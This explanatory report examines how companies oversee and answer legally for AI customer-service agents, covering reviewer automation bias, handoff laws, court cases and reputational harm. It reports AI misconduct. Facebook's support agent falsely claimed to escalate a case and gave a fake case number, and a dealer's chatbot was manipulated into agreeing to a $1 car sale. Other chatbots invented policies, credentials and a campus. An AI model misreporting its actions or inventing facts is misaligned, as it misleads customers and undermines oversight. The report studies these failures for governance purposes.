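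Checking the agent's reply against the price list would have caught the error, but checking it against the company's email would not, because the two agreed. CXM recommends that an agent recheck the source system when a customer disputes a price, and hand the conversation to a person if it can't. A company could also put every chat in which a customer disputes a stated fact at the top of the reviewers' queue. These chats would be a small share of the traffic, and the customer has already identified the statement to check.

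### Reviewers who trust the system too much

In the earlier example, the LLM judge sent about 20,000 chats to human reviewers, and only about 1 in 220 contained a fault. Faults this rare are easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for an object in cluttered images. Participants missed the object 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. After many images without an object, people stop searching sooner.

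People also tend to stop monitoring when a machine does it for them, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students watch instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed a response. When the computer failed to prompt them, those students missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% of the same events for students without a computer. A reviewer who reads only what the judge has flagged is in the same position, because nothing draws their attention to the faults the judge missed.

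Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, though less than inexperienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms and told them the suggestions came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

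None of these experiments involved customer service chats. A reviewer with the returns policy open can check a reply much more easily than a radiologist can check a suggested rating. But the reviewer has about two minutes per chat, and the agent's wrong answers are fluent and sound confident.

Some companies have a person approve certain actions before the agent takes them, such as refunds above $200. This avoids the main weakness of monitoring, since the reviewer can stop an error before it reaches the customer, but it is just as exposed to automation bias. If an employee reviews 300 refunds a day and 1 in 500 should be refused, most days will have none to refuse, and an employee who approves everything will appear to be doing the job well.

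Companies can at least measure the problem by planting known faults in the queue, as airport security does when it adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted faults, they are probably missing around 30% of the real ones, or more if the planted ones are easier to spot. Planting faults also makes them less rare, which should help reviewers to keep looking. Companies can also hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has decided, though this takes longer, and reviewers can still guess that a chat is in the queue for a reason.

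### Getting through to a person

A handoff should be the simplest control, since it gives the problem to someone who can investigate it. But it works only if the transfer happens, and an AI agent can falsely claim that it has.

In April 2026 Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video creator, spent days asking Facebook's AI support agent to help him change the name on his page. He sent dozens of messages and kept asking for a human. The agent said it was escalating his case and gave him a case number. When he asked whether it had made up the ticket to satisfy him, it answered "Yeah, kinda" and said the number was fake.

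That confession is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bennett's question suggested the answer and models often agree with what a user suggests. But Mitchell reports that the agent had no way to transfer him to a person, so any promise to escalate was false regardless of the case number given. The ticketing software could prevent this particular failure by issuing the case number itself and showing it to the customer outside the agent's reply.

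Companies also have a financial reason to make handoffs rare. Many judge an agent by "containment", the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Suppose 700 of 1,000 customers never reach one, and 200 of those 700 gave up. The containment rate is 70%, but the agent solved only 500 problems. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, points out that solved and abandoned problems look identical on a dashboard that tracks containment. A monitoring team that relies on this measure would see an improvement when the agent got worse at transferring people.

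Lawmakers have started to require a way out of automated customer service. California's AB 1609, signed in September 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which analysed an earlier version of the bill, described the problem as "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated responses.

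The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, these businesses must let customers ask for a human with an ordinary phrase or menu choice. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer a specific appointment within one business day. They must also try to keep later waits under 15 minutes each and an hour in total.

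The 15-minute rule allows longer waits, since a company that chooses the appointment can leave the customer waiting until the next day. A company also meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so the law mostly requires a sound procedure and doesn't guarantee that any given customer will reach someone. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can enforce them. Credit reporting agencies are exempt, as are hospitals for nearly all dealings with patients, including billing.

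New York City's consumer protection department proposed its own rule on October 20, 2026. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) describes it as a requirement to let customers talk to a person. Brinsa describes a less strict rule, under which a business with an automated system and no route to a person would be presumed to be breaking the rule but could try to prove otherwise. The standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative such as an email address or a callback.

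The proposal goes further than California's law in two ways. A business that promises customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably gives people irrelevant or wrong information would be engaging in a deceptive practice, so the proposal covers the agent's answers as well as the handoff to a human. Businesses would also have to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations they resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would include some of the failures that the containment figure leaves out, but not customers who gave up for good.

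Reaching a person doesn't solve a customer's problem if that person can't reverse a charge, as Brinsa notes, or if they look up the answer in the same outdated document as the agent. These rules mostly help customers who already suspect something is wrong. Who Gives A Crap's customer wrote in because the price per roll had apparently doubled. If the typo had been $79.50 for 48 rolls, the customer might have paid it.

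## Legal liability for what the agent says and does

When a customer loses money because of an agent's mistake, the company may point to its governance, for example that it tested the agent, paid people to read the chats and fixed the fault within a day. Whether this helps in court depends mostly on which legal rule the customer relies on. Under some rules, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under others, only the result counts, such as whether a statement misled customers, so a company can be liable even if its procedures were excellent.

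### What reasonable care means

Negligence is the best-known rule about care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of the loss.

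If the retailer's agent gives 100 wrong answers in 50,000 conversations a month, and each one costs a customer $150, the total loss is $15,000 a month. Paying employees $25 an hour to spend two minutes on every conversation would cost about $42,000 a month, so the retailer isn't negligent by Hand's test if it doesn't do this. A coded check on delivery dates might cost $1,000 a month and prevent half of the wrong answers, saving customers $7,500, so the retailer probably is negligent if it leaves that check out.

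Judges rarely do this calculation so literally, and many legal systems don't use the formula at all. But reasonable care doesn't generally mean zero errors, so a company can meet the standard and still have an agent that sometimes gives wrong answers. Records of testing and review can help the company prove that it took reasonable care, but they can also be used against it. A log showing that testers found the invented loyalty club in March and that nobody had fixed it by June may be the customer's best evidence.

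Under contract law, having taken care is usually no defense. A shop that has validly promised a refund must pay it, however well it trained the person or software that made the promise.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The most cited chatbot case began on November 11, 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out applications after the trip.

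Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee quoted a fare of about $380 each way. No evidence shows that the employee mentioned when to apply for the reduction. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduction on November 17. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

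Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body, which treated it as negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss.

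Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The famous separate-entity defence is therefore his paraphrase of the airline's argument. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

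Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. But the airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and it relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy of them. The decision also mentions no evidence of testing, so the case doesn't establish that a company with good test records would lose.

Moffatt had claimed $880. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. (His calculation contains two slips of $10, both in the airline's favour. The fares and taxes he lists give damages of $670.88.)

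The ruling has little weight as a precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The chatbot also answered Moffatt before ChatGPT's release, so it probably wasn't built on a large language model.

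### The clinic whose chatbot invented two specialists

A German appeal court has since decided a case much closer to those in earlier sections. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company in Recklinghausen, had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. The company's two managing directors are doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered an appointment. When the question was reworded, it also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist.

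Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the website had never claimed otherwise. An outside contractor had built the chatbot, which, according to the company, had learned only from the website and similar material.

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent a warning letter, and the company immediately switched off the chatbot. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist. This was a good response by the standards of most governance frameworks, but the company refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements recurred, and the association sued.

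On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on every point. The claim rested on Germany's ban on misleading commercial practices, under which a court can order a company to stop without finding it at fault. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could trace why it had given those answers, and that it had no reason to expect them. The judges replied that the chatbot was a technical tool that the company had chosen to use and could control. They reasoned that since the company had easily stopped the false answers afterwards, it must have had enough influence over the chatbot all along.

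The court added that the company would also have lost if liability had depended on whether it had been careful. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so a careful company would have expected the question and made sure the answer was correct before launch. The court did not decide whether a company is liable for answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

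The judges ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay €260 for the warning letter, plus the costs of the case. Breaching the order can bring a fine of up to €250,000, but only if the breach is culpable. So although the company's procedures couldn't prevent the order, records of careful work might help it avoid the fine if the chatbot repeats the claim.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats this ruling and Moffatt as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to static web pages. That seems right insofar as a chatbot's statements count as the company's own, but the legal claims in the two cases differed. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care, whereas Aesthetify would have lost even if it had. The Hamm ruling may also change. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*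 (2026), it was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich and Berlin

Two weeks later, a Munich court went further in a case about Google's "AI Overview", a summary that a language model writes from web pages and that Google shows above many of its search results. In January 2026, searches for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced overviews that began with "Yes". The overviews described subscription traps and changing company names, and advised readers what to do about them.

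None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious firms. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. The publisher complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address the publisher had used and referred the publisher to an online form. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information.

On May 28, the Munich court granted most of the injunction that the publisher and its subsidiary had sought (LG München I, 2026). German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after a clear warning. The judges held that this protection did not apply because the overview was Google's own statement, with its own wording, structure and conclusions. They applied a rule that anyone who directly causes such an infringement must stop, even without fault.

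Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check. But a speaker doesn't escape liability for a false statement just because further research would expose it, and German courts already apply this rule when people read only a newspaper's front page. The judges noted that a summary nobody could rely on without opening every link would be much less useful than Google claimed.

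A company should be cautious about reading too much into this ruling. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that it is an interim injunction. The publisher was a third party defending its reputation, not a customer seeking money, and Google had received a complaint before the case began. Google has told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intends to appeal.

Google won a different case four days later. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor objected to AI summaries that named cheap imitations of its brands. Trade mark law covers only a company's use of a brand in its own commercial communication. The judges found that users understood the summaries as a new format for search results, and that Google did not steer the summaries' content. They rejected the trade mark claim and another under competition law.

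The two courts disagree about whose words an AI summary contains, though they were applying different laws. This matters less for a shop's own agent. The law firm SKW Schwarz concludes from both rulings that a company loses the special protection given to search engines when people understand the AI's output as the company's own statement. A customer who asks a retailer's agent about the retailer's returns policy can hardly understand the answer any other way. The Berlin reasoning would help only an agent that summarises other people's pages, such as one that reports what reviewers think of the headphones.

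A Hamburg court also held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for a false claim that a German association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

### Where careful procedures won

In June 2025 a user in China asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot invented a campus and, as Sixth Tone reported, kept insisting that the campus existed after he challenged it. It then promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

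The user lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains the court's reasoning, which addresses governance more directly than any of the other cases. The court classed generative AI as a service, so China's strict rules for defective products didn't apply and the user had to prove fault. Chinese law requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy but does not require every answer to be right. The court found that the company had done enough by displaying warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat, completing the required security filings, and showing that it used several layers of safeguards.

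Neither side appealed. Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, advises AI companies to keep governance logs, incident logs and old versions of their warnings so they can prove the same things.

A retailer shouldn't assume it would win in the same way. The court stressed that a general-purpose chatbot gets many unpredictable questions from every field, which makes checking each answer unrealistic. A retailer's agent mostly answers questions about the retailer's own shop, and the retailer already knows those answers. The court said it would expect more in areas such as health care and counselling. The user in that case had also shown no real loss.

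OpenAI won a similar case in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen the warnings about errors, soon established that the story was false and never published it. One of the court's several grounds was that Walters had not shown negligence, given OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users. In both cases, the defendant offered its own models to the public for general use, and the disputed statements were not about its own prices or policies.

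### When a promise binds the company

In law, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else. A shop assistant who approves a refund without permission can still bind the shop if the shop's own conduct, such as putting him behind the returns desk, would lead a reasonable customer to think he had permission. Lawyers call this apparent authority.

Software isn't a legal person, so strictly speaking it can't hold authority, but courts can reach much the same result by treating its output as the company's own statement. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets a customer form a contract with an "electronic agent", a program that acts without human review. In those states, a company can't escape a contract merely because no employee approved it.

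A company's liability is limited by what the customer could reasonably believe. In 2003 a Singapore website listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The Court of Appeal held that the buyers knew the price was a mistake and that the contracts were void. In 2023 a California car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 after a visitor instructed it to agree to anything. The same reasoning would presumably have protected the dealer, but this was never tested in court. The promise of 100,000 yuan in Hangzhou was not binding either, partly because the user could not reasonably take it as a commitment by the company.

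Plausible false promises are a problem for governance because they are hard to catch and may bind the company. A judge is unlikely to decide that a customer should have known "You have 45 days" was false. A shop doesn't need a filter to protect it from an absurd promise like "free headphones for life", which is easy to spot and usually costs nothing.

Even a believable promise isn't always a contract. Common-law courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, and a customer who is told about a refund after buying has usually given nothing new. That customer may have to claim for misrepresentation instead, where the aim is to undo the harm of the false statement and not to make it come true. The difference can be large:

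- A customer asks on day 20, hears that the limit is 45 days, and waits until day 40. The false answer cost them a full refund that they could have had.
- A customer asks on day 34 and hears that a full refund is available. They had already missed the deadline, so the false answer may have cost them only the postage.

Moffatt's award doesn't follow this distinction closely. Rivers said he was putting Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, but he awarded roughly what Moffatt would have saved if the chatbot had been right.

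British law gives more protection to customers who buy services. Under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, anything a trader says or writes about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy the service or when making a later decision about it. A British passenger in Moffatt's position could therefore argue that the airline had to honour the 90 days, and evidence of careful testing would not be a defence.

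Mistakes become harder to judge when the customer uses software too. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to automatic trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed them, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. Since no human had known about the trades when they happened, the court asked what the programmer on the profiting side had known when he wrote his software. It could do so because that software always responded to the same input in the same way. If a customer's AI agent accepts an absurd offer from a shop's AI agent, neither agent's programmer could have predicted the conversation, so courts will need another way to decide who should have noticed the mistake.

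### What a disclaimer is worth

Many companies warn under the chat window that the AI can make mistakes. Such warnings counted in favour of the companies in the Hangzhou and Georgia cases. Companies whose AI answers questions about their own business have had much less success arguing that customers should check the answers.

Aesthetify argued that people know chatbots make errors and would check the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The Hamm judges found no basis for this in experience. They thought many customers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and suspected the company would not have installed the chatbot if it believed its customers distrusted it. The Munich judges made a similar point about Google. A company that presents a tool as a convenient source of answers can't easily argue that nobody should have relied on it.

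A disclaimer may work better if it is specific and appears when the agent makes the statement it qualifies. Under section 50 of the British Act, a statement is subject to anything the trader said or wrote on the same occasion to qualify it. With a notice such as "Refund dates in this chat are estimates, and your order page shows the binding date", the customer knows to check the order page. A general warning in terms of use that the customer accepted two years ago probably adds very little.

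A disclaimer does not make a misleading statement accurate. At most, it affects whether the customer's reliance was reasonable or whether the company took enough care. If a regulator only has to show that the average consumer was likely to be misled, the disclaimer matters only as far as it changes what that consumer would believe.

### The statutes in December 2026

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system are clearly told that it is one, no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The Act uses "provider" more broadly than this field usually does. The term includes a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, so a retailer that builds its own agent on a rented model may well count. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,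 whichever is higher. The Act has no general defence of due process for this duty, though authorities must consider negligence and the company's precautions when they set a fine.

Procedure can fully satisfy this duty, since a fixed label at the top of the chat doesn't depend on what the model generates. But the label doesn't affect whether the answers are correct, and the Munich judges noted that the Act leaves people's remedies under national law intact.

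The new Product Liability Directive is broader. EU countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. The Hangzhou court took the opposite view. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence and can't exclude that liability by contract. A company that sells software under its own name can count as the manufacturer.

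Careful testing is not a defence in itself. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence. The defence depends on what was knowable, however hard the company tried, and language models are now widely known to invent things. Records can still help a company show that its product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. They also matter because a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

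The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a lost refund. Advice to charge a swollen battery overnight might lead to a claim, though this is uncertain because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim over a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A court would have to decide whether an agent's bad advice is more like that column or a fault in a machine.

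California's AB 316 is much narrower. Since January 1, 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That rules out the argument Rivers attributed to Air Canada. The law creates no new liability and leaves other defences alone, so a company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. In a negligence claim, evidence of good governance is as useful as before.

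The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces general consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied it. The CMA expects them to test the agent before release, have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and correct faults quickly. One example it gives is a refunds agent that overlooks the shop's own extended returns period.

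The CMA tells businesses that "if an AI agent does something illegal, you will be responsible." Its guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the law behind it is. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The Act's due diligence defence applies only to criminal offences, so a false statement that is likely to change an average consumer's decision breaches the civil rules however well the company prepared its agent.

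Good procedures still matter to a regulator in practice. It has to choose which companies to investigate and how much to fine them, and a firm that found its own fault and repaid its customers is a less attractive target. (Banks, brokers and clinics also answer to their own regulators.)

### Who pays

The contract usually prevents the deployer from passing the cost to the firm that supplied the model. Large providers' standard business terms typically offer no warranty that answers will be accurate, and cap liability at about what the deployer paid over the previous 12 months. Many providers also promise to cover copyright claims, but that doesn't help a deployer whose agent gives a wrong answer about refunds.

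If the retailer pays its provider 5 cents per conversation, 50,000 conversations a month cost $30,000 a year. The wrong answers in the earlier example cost $180,000 a year, so the cap would cover only a sixth of the loss even if the provider accepted fault for all of them. A very large deployer can negotiate better terms, and a specialist vendor of customer service agents may offer more than a model provider does. But any such contract only determines how the two companies divide the loss afterwards. The customer can still claim against the retailer, just as Aesthetify was answerable for its contractor's work.

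Insurers are also becoming more careful. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says that "Courts, regulators and insurers are sending businesses the bill." In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation. The exclusions could therefore remove cover for a battery fire or a false accusation like the one in Munich. They make no difference to a disputed refund, which these policies never covered.

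Claims for purely financial loss usually fall under a company's professional liability policy, if it has one. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for these policies and for those that protect directors. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Companies that bought their insurance before they had an agent should check for such clauses at each renewal. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover the agent's mistakes, but the company won't know for certain until it makes a claim.

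Some insurers now cover this risk. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from underperforming AI tools. Armilla assesses the model before offering cover, so good test results can help a company get insured even where a court would ignore them. The policy pays when performance falls well below that first assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. It might never pay out for an agent that keeps giving wrong answers at the rate its owner measured before release.

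## Damage to reputation and harm to customers

Few customers who get a wrong answer about a refund will go to court. If they notice the mistake, they are more likely to complain, warn their friends or shop elsewhere. A company may therefore lose more through its reputation than through damages. This gives it a reason to prevent errors even where the law doesn't, but only errors that customers are likely to notice.

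### How customers react to a false recommendation

In August 2026, Sayyed Khawar Abbas, Hafiz Muhammad Junaid and Aseel Smerat published an experiment with 590 consumers in 15 European countries. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* that each participant read a short scenario in which an AI shopping assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with a hallucination. Participants then rated how far the service had violated their expectations, with an average score of 4.48 after a hallucinated recommendation and 2.18 after an accurate one.

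The researchers also showed some participants, chosen at random, a transparency notice about the system. The notice did not significantly soften reactions to a hallucination. People who thought the assistant was transparent tended to react differently, but they gave that opinion after reading the scenario, so their reaction may have influenced it.

Participants who felt more let down became more sceptical and trusted the assistant less. Those who lost more trust were less willing to use the assistant again or buy the product, and more likely to criticise it to others. Once the researchers accounted for the loss of trust, the hallucination had no significant direct effect on any of these intentions. A company might therefore be able to keep its customers by restoring their trust, but the experiment didn't test any way to do that. In 25 earlier interviews, consumers who had encountered AI errors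 while shopping generally thought fixing the cause was more useful than apologising.

These findings are based on what people said they would do about an imaginary purchase. The participants were English-speaking volunteers recruited online, with many more from some countries than others. A customer returning real headphones might be angrier, or might stay with the shop because it is the cheapest.

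### Whether a machine's mistake costs the company more

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found in eight experiments that people judged a brand less harshly for harm caused by an algorithm's error than for the same harm caused by a person's. People thought the algorithm had less of a mind and therefore held it less responsible.

But Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also found that people were less forgiving if the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, or did a subjective or interactive task. An AI support agent that has a first name and chats with customers meets at least three of those conditions.

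In *Rage Against the Machine*, Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. Customers thought a chatbot had no intentions or control, so they didn't hold it responsible for poor service and put more of the blame on the company.

The kind of mistake seems to matter too. *When AI Fails* (2026) reports two experiments in which Americans imagined booking a holiday through a travel agency. In the first, with 232 participants, a failed recommendation damaged their loyalty more when it came from a human agent than from an AI system. The second, with 225 participants, compared recommending a museum that was closed for the season with recommending one that didn't exist. The difference mattered little when the agent was human, but participants were less willing to stay loyal to the agency or recommend it when an AI system had invented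 the museum than when it had suggested the closed one.

On this evidence, a refund agent that invents a loyalty club will probably hurt the retailer's reputation more than one that quotes last year's deadline, even if both errors cost the customer $150.

Research on giving the agent a human name or face is divided. *When chatbots cause trouble* found that customers were more inclined to avoid a brand after a less human-like chatbot failed. *Blame the bot*, which used data from a telecom company and four experiments, found that a human-like chatbot lowered angry customers' opinion of the firm and their intention to buy from it. Both could be right if the effect depends on the customer's mood. Many people who contact customer service are already angry, so the second result is probably the safer guide for customer service.

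### What happens to share prices

Evidence about money is much thinner than evidence about intentions. Researchers who study share prices usually compare a share's return after an event with the return they would have expected without it, and add up the daily differences:

$$\text{CAR} = \sum_{t}\left(R_t - \hat{R}_t\right)$$

Here $R_t$ is the actual return on day $t$, $\hat{R}_t$ is the expected return, and CAR is the cumulative abnormal return. If a share falls 5% over three days when its expected fall, based on the wider market, was 1%, the CAR is −4%.

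*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) calculated an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04% for five US firms that had AI incidents. With so few firms, one could account for most of that average. For example, one firm down 81% and four down 6% would give almost the same figure. The firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower cash flows than others, which might mean that incidents weaken firms or that weak firms have more incidents. "AI incident" is also a far wider category than wrong answers in a support chat.

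The loss across the financial industry was 0.13% over three days, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary weekly movements.

### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025 the code editor Cursor began logging some users out when they switched between devices. When one user asked why, an AI customer support agent named "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy, which did not exist.

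Michael Truell, cofounder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, confirmed on Reddit that a "front-line AI support bot" had given an incorrect response. He wrote that users were free to use several machines and that the company was investigating a bug. He apologised for the confusion and later said that Cursor would label AI replies to support emails.

The number of customers who left is much less certain. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, wrote of "a wave of cancellations" but described only reports that users were cancelling. Anysphere did not answer her request for comment. The one customer she named who had stopped using Cursor did so because of a different fault, a persistent error that repeated stock replies from support had not fixed. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* reported that many users threatened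 to cancel and some did. Neither article gave a number.

According to CX Network, the correction came about three hours after the false answer. Users called the policy "asinine", which suggests that at least some of them believed it was real and were angry about the rule itself. A company can evidently lose customers over a hallucination before anyone realizes the answer is false.

Others objected to the name. The AI adviser Cassie Kozyrkov wrote that users hate being tricked by a machine posing as a human. *When customers know it's AI* describes a similar loss of trust among people who discover that an AI system wrote an apology they received.

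Any harm to Anysphere's business from the episode is hard to see from outside. The company had about $100 million in annual revenue at the time. Two months later it reported more than $500 million on an annualised basis and raised money at a valuation of $9.9 billion. It might have grown even faster without the episode, but a company whose product is in such demand can evidently survive one, while a shop whose customers can buy the same headphones next door might not.

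### Why famous failures are a poor sample

The Cursor incident made the news because the story was easy to tell and Cursor's customers spend a lot of time online. DPD's swearing chatbot and Woolworths' tale of an angry mother made the news for the same reasons. An error such as a wrong postage fee rarely does.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a month, one absurd and 99 dull. If the absurd error has a 5% chance of reaching the news and each dull one has a 0.01% chance, the expected number of stories is 0.05 from the absurd error and about 0.01 from all the dull ones combined. The absurd error would account for around 83% of the expected coverage, despite being only 1% of the errors.

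News reports also don't give the total number of answers an agent produced, so readers can't work out its error rate. Nobody outside the company knows whether Sam had answered a thousand emails correctly that week or a hundred thousand. Collections such as the AI Incident Database don't solve this, because they rely heavily on news reports. A company also can't conclude much from staying out of the news, since an agent that made only dull errors would have a good chance of going unreported for years.

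A company that judges its risk from news coverage tends to spend too much on preventing strange replies and too little on preventing ordinary wrong ones.

### The customer who gives up

A customer might ask on day 20 whether they can return their headphones, and the agent might wrongly say that the limit is 14 days. If the customer believes it and never contacts the shop again, they lose a $150 refund that the shop should have paid. The error may go unnoticed, because the shop's records show only a short, polite conversation that no employee had to join.

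A company is more likely to hear about a false promise than a false refusal, because the customer returns to claim what was promised. Suppose an agent makes 50 false promises and 50 false refusals in a month, and customers complain about 60% of the promises and 10% of the refusals. The company receives 30 complaints about promises and 5 about refusals. If it relies on complaints, it will conclude that its agent is much too generous and instruct it to be stricter, which will probably produce more false refusals.

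The complaint rates in that example are invented, but people do often accept a refusal. Customers of health insurers on the US marketplace HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, according to the research group KFF. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that customers appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials was probably lower among those that nobody appealed, but it is unlikely to have been zero.

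Reputation therefore does little to protect customers who believe a false refusal, because they don't know there is anything to complain about. The company has to look for false refusals itself, for example by checking a random sample of conversations that ended in "no" against the order records. It has little financial reason to do so, because every false refusal it finds will cost it money, so its reason has to be that the money belongs to the customer.

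### People who are ill, in debt or in distress

A false refusal does more harm to some people than to others. For example, a customer who has fallen behind on their energy bills might ask the supplier's agent whether they can pause payments, and the agent might say no even though the supplier has a hardship scheme. A customer with savings would pay the bill and perhaps complain later, but one without savings may borrow at a high rate to pay it, and may be too tired or ashamed to ask again.

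The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we have special duties to people whose interests depend heavily on what we do, even if we promised them nothing. On that view, a clinic or an energy supplier owes its customers more care than a headphone shop does, because a patient or a person in debt depends more on the answer. The shop owes more care than usual when someone writes about a swollen battery.

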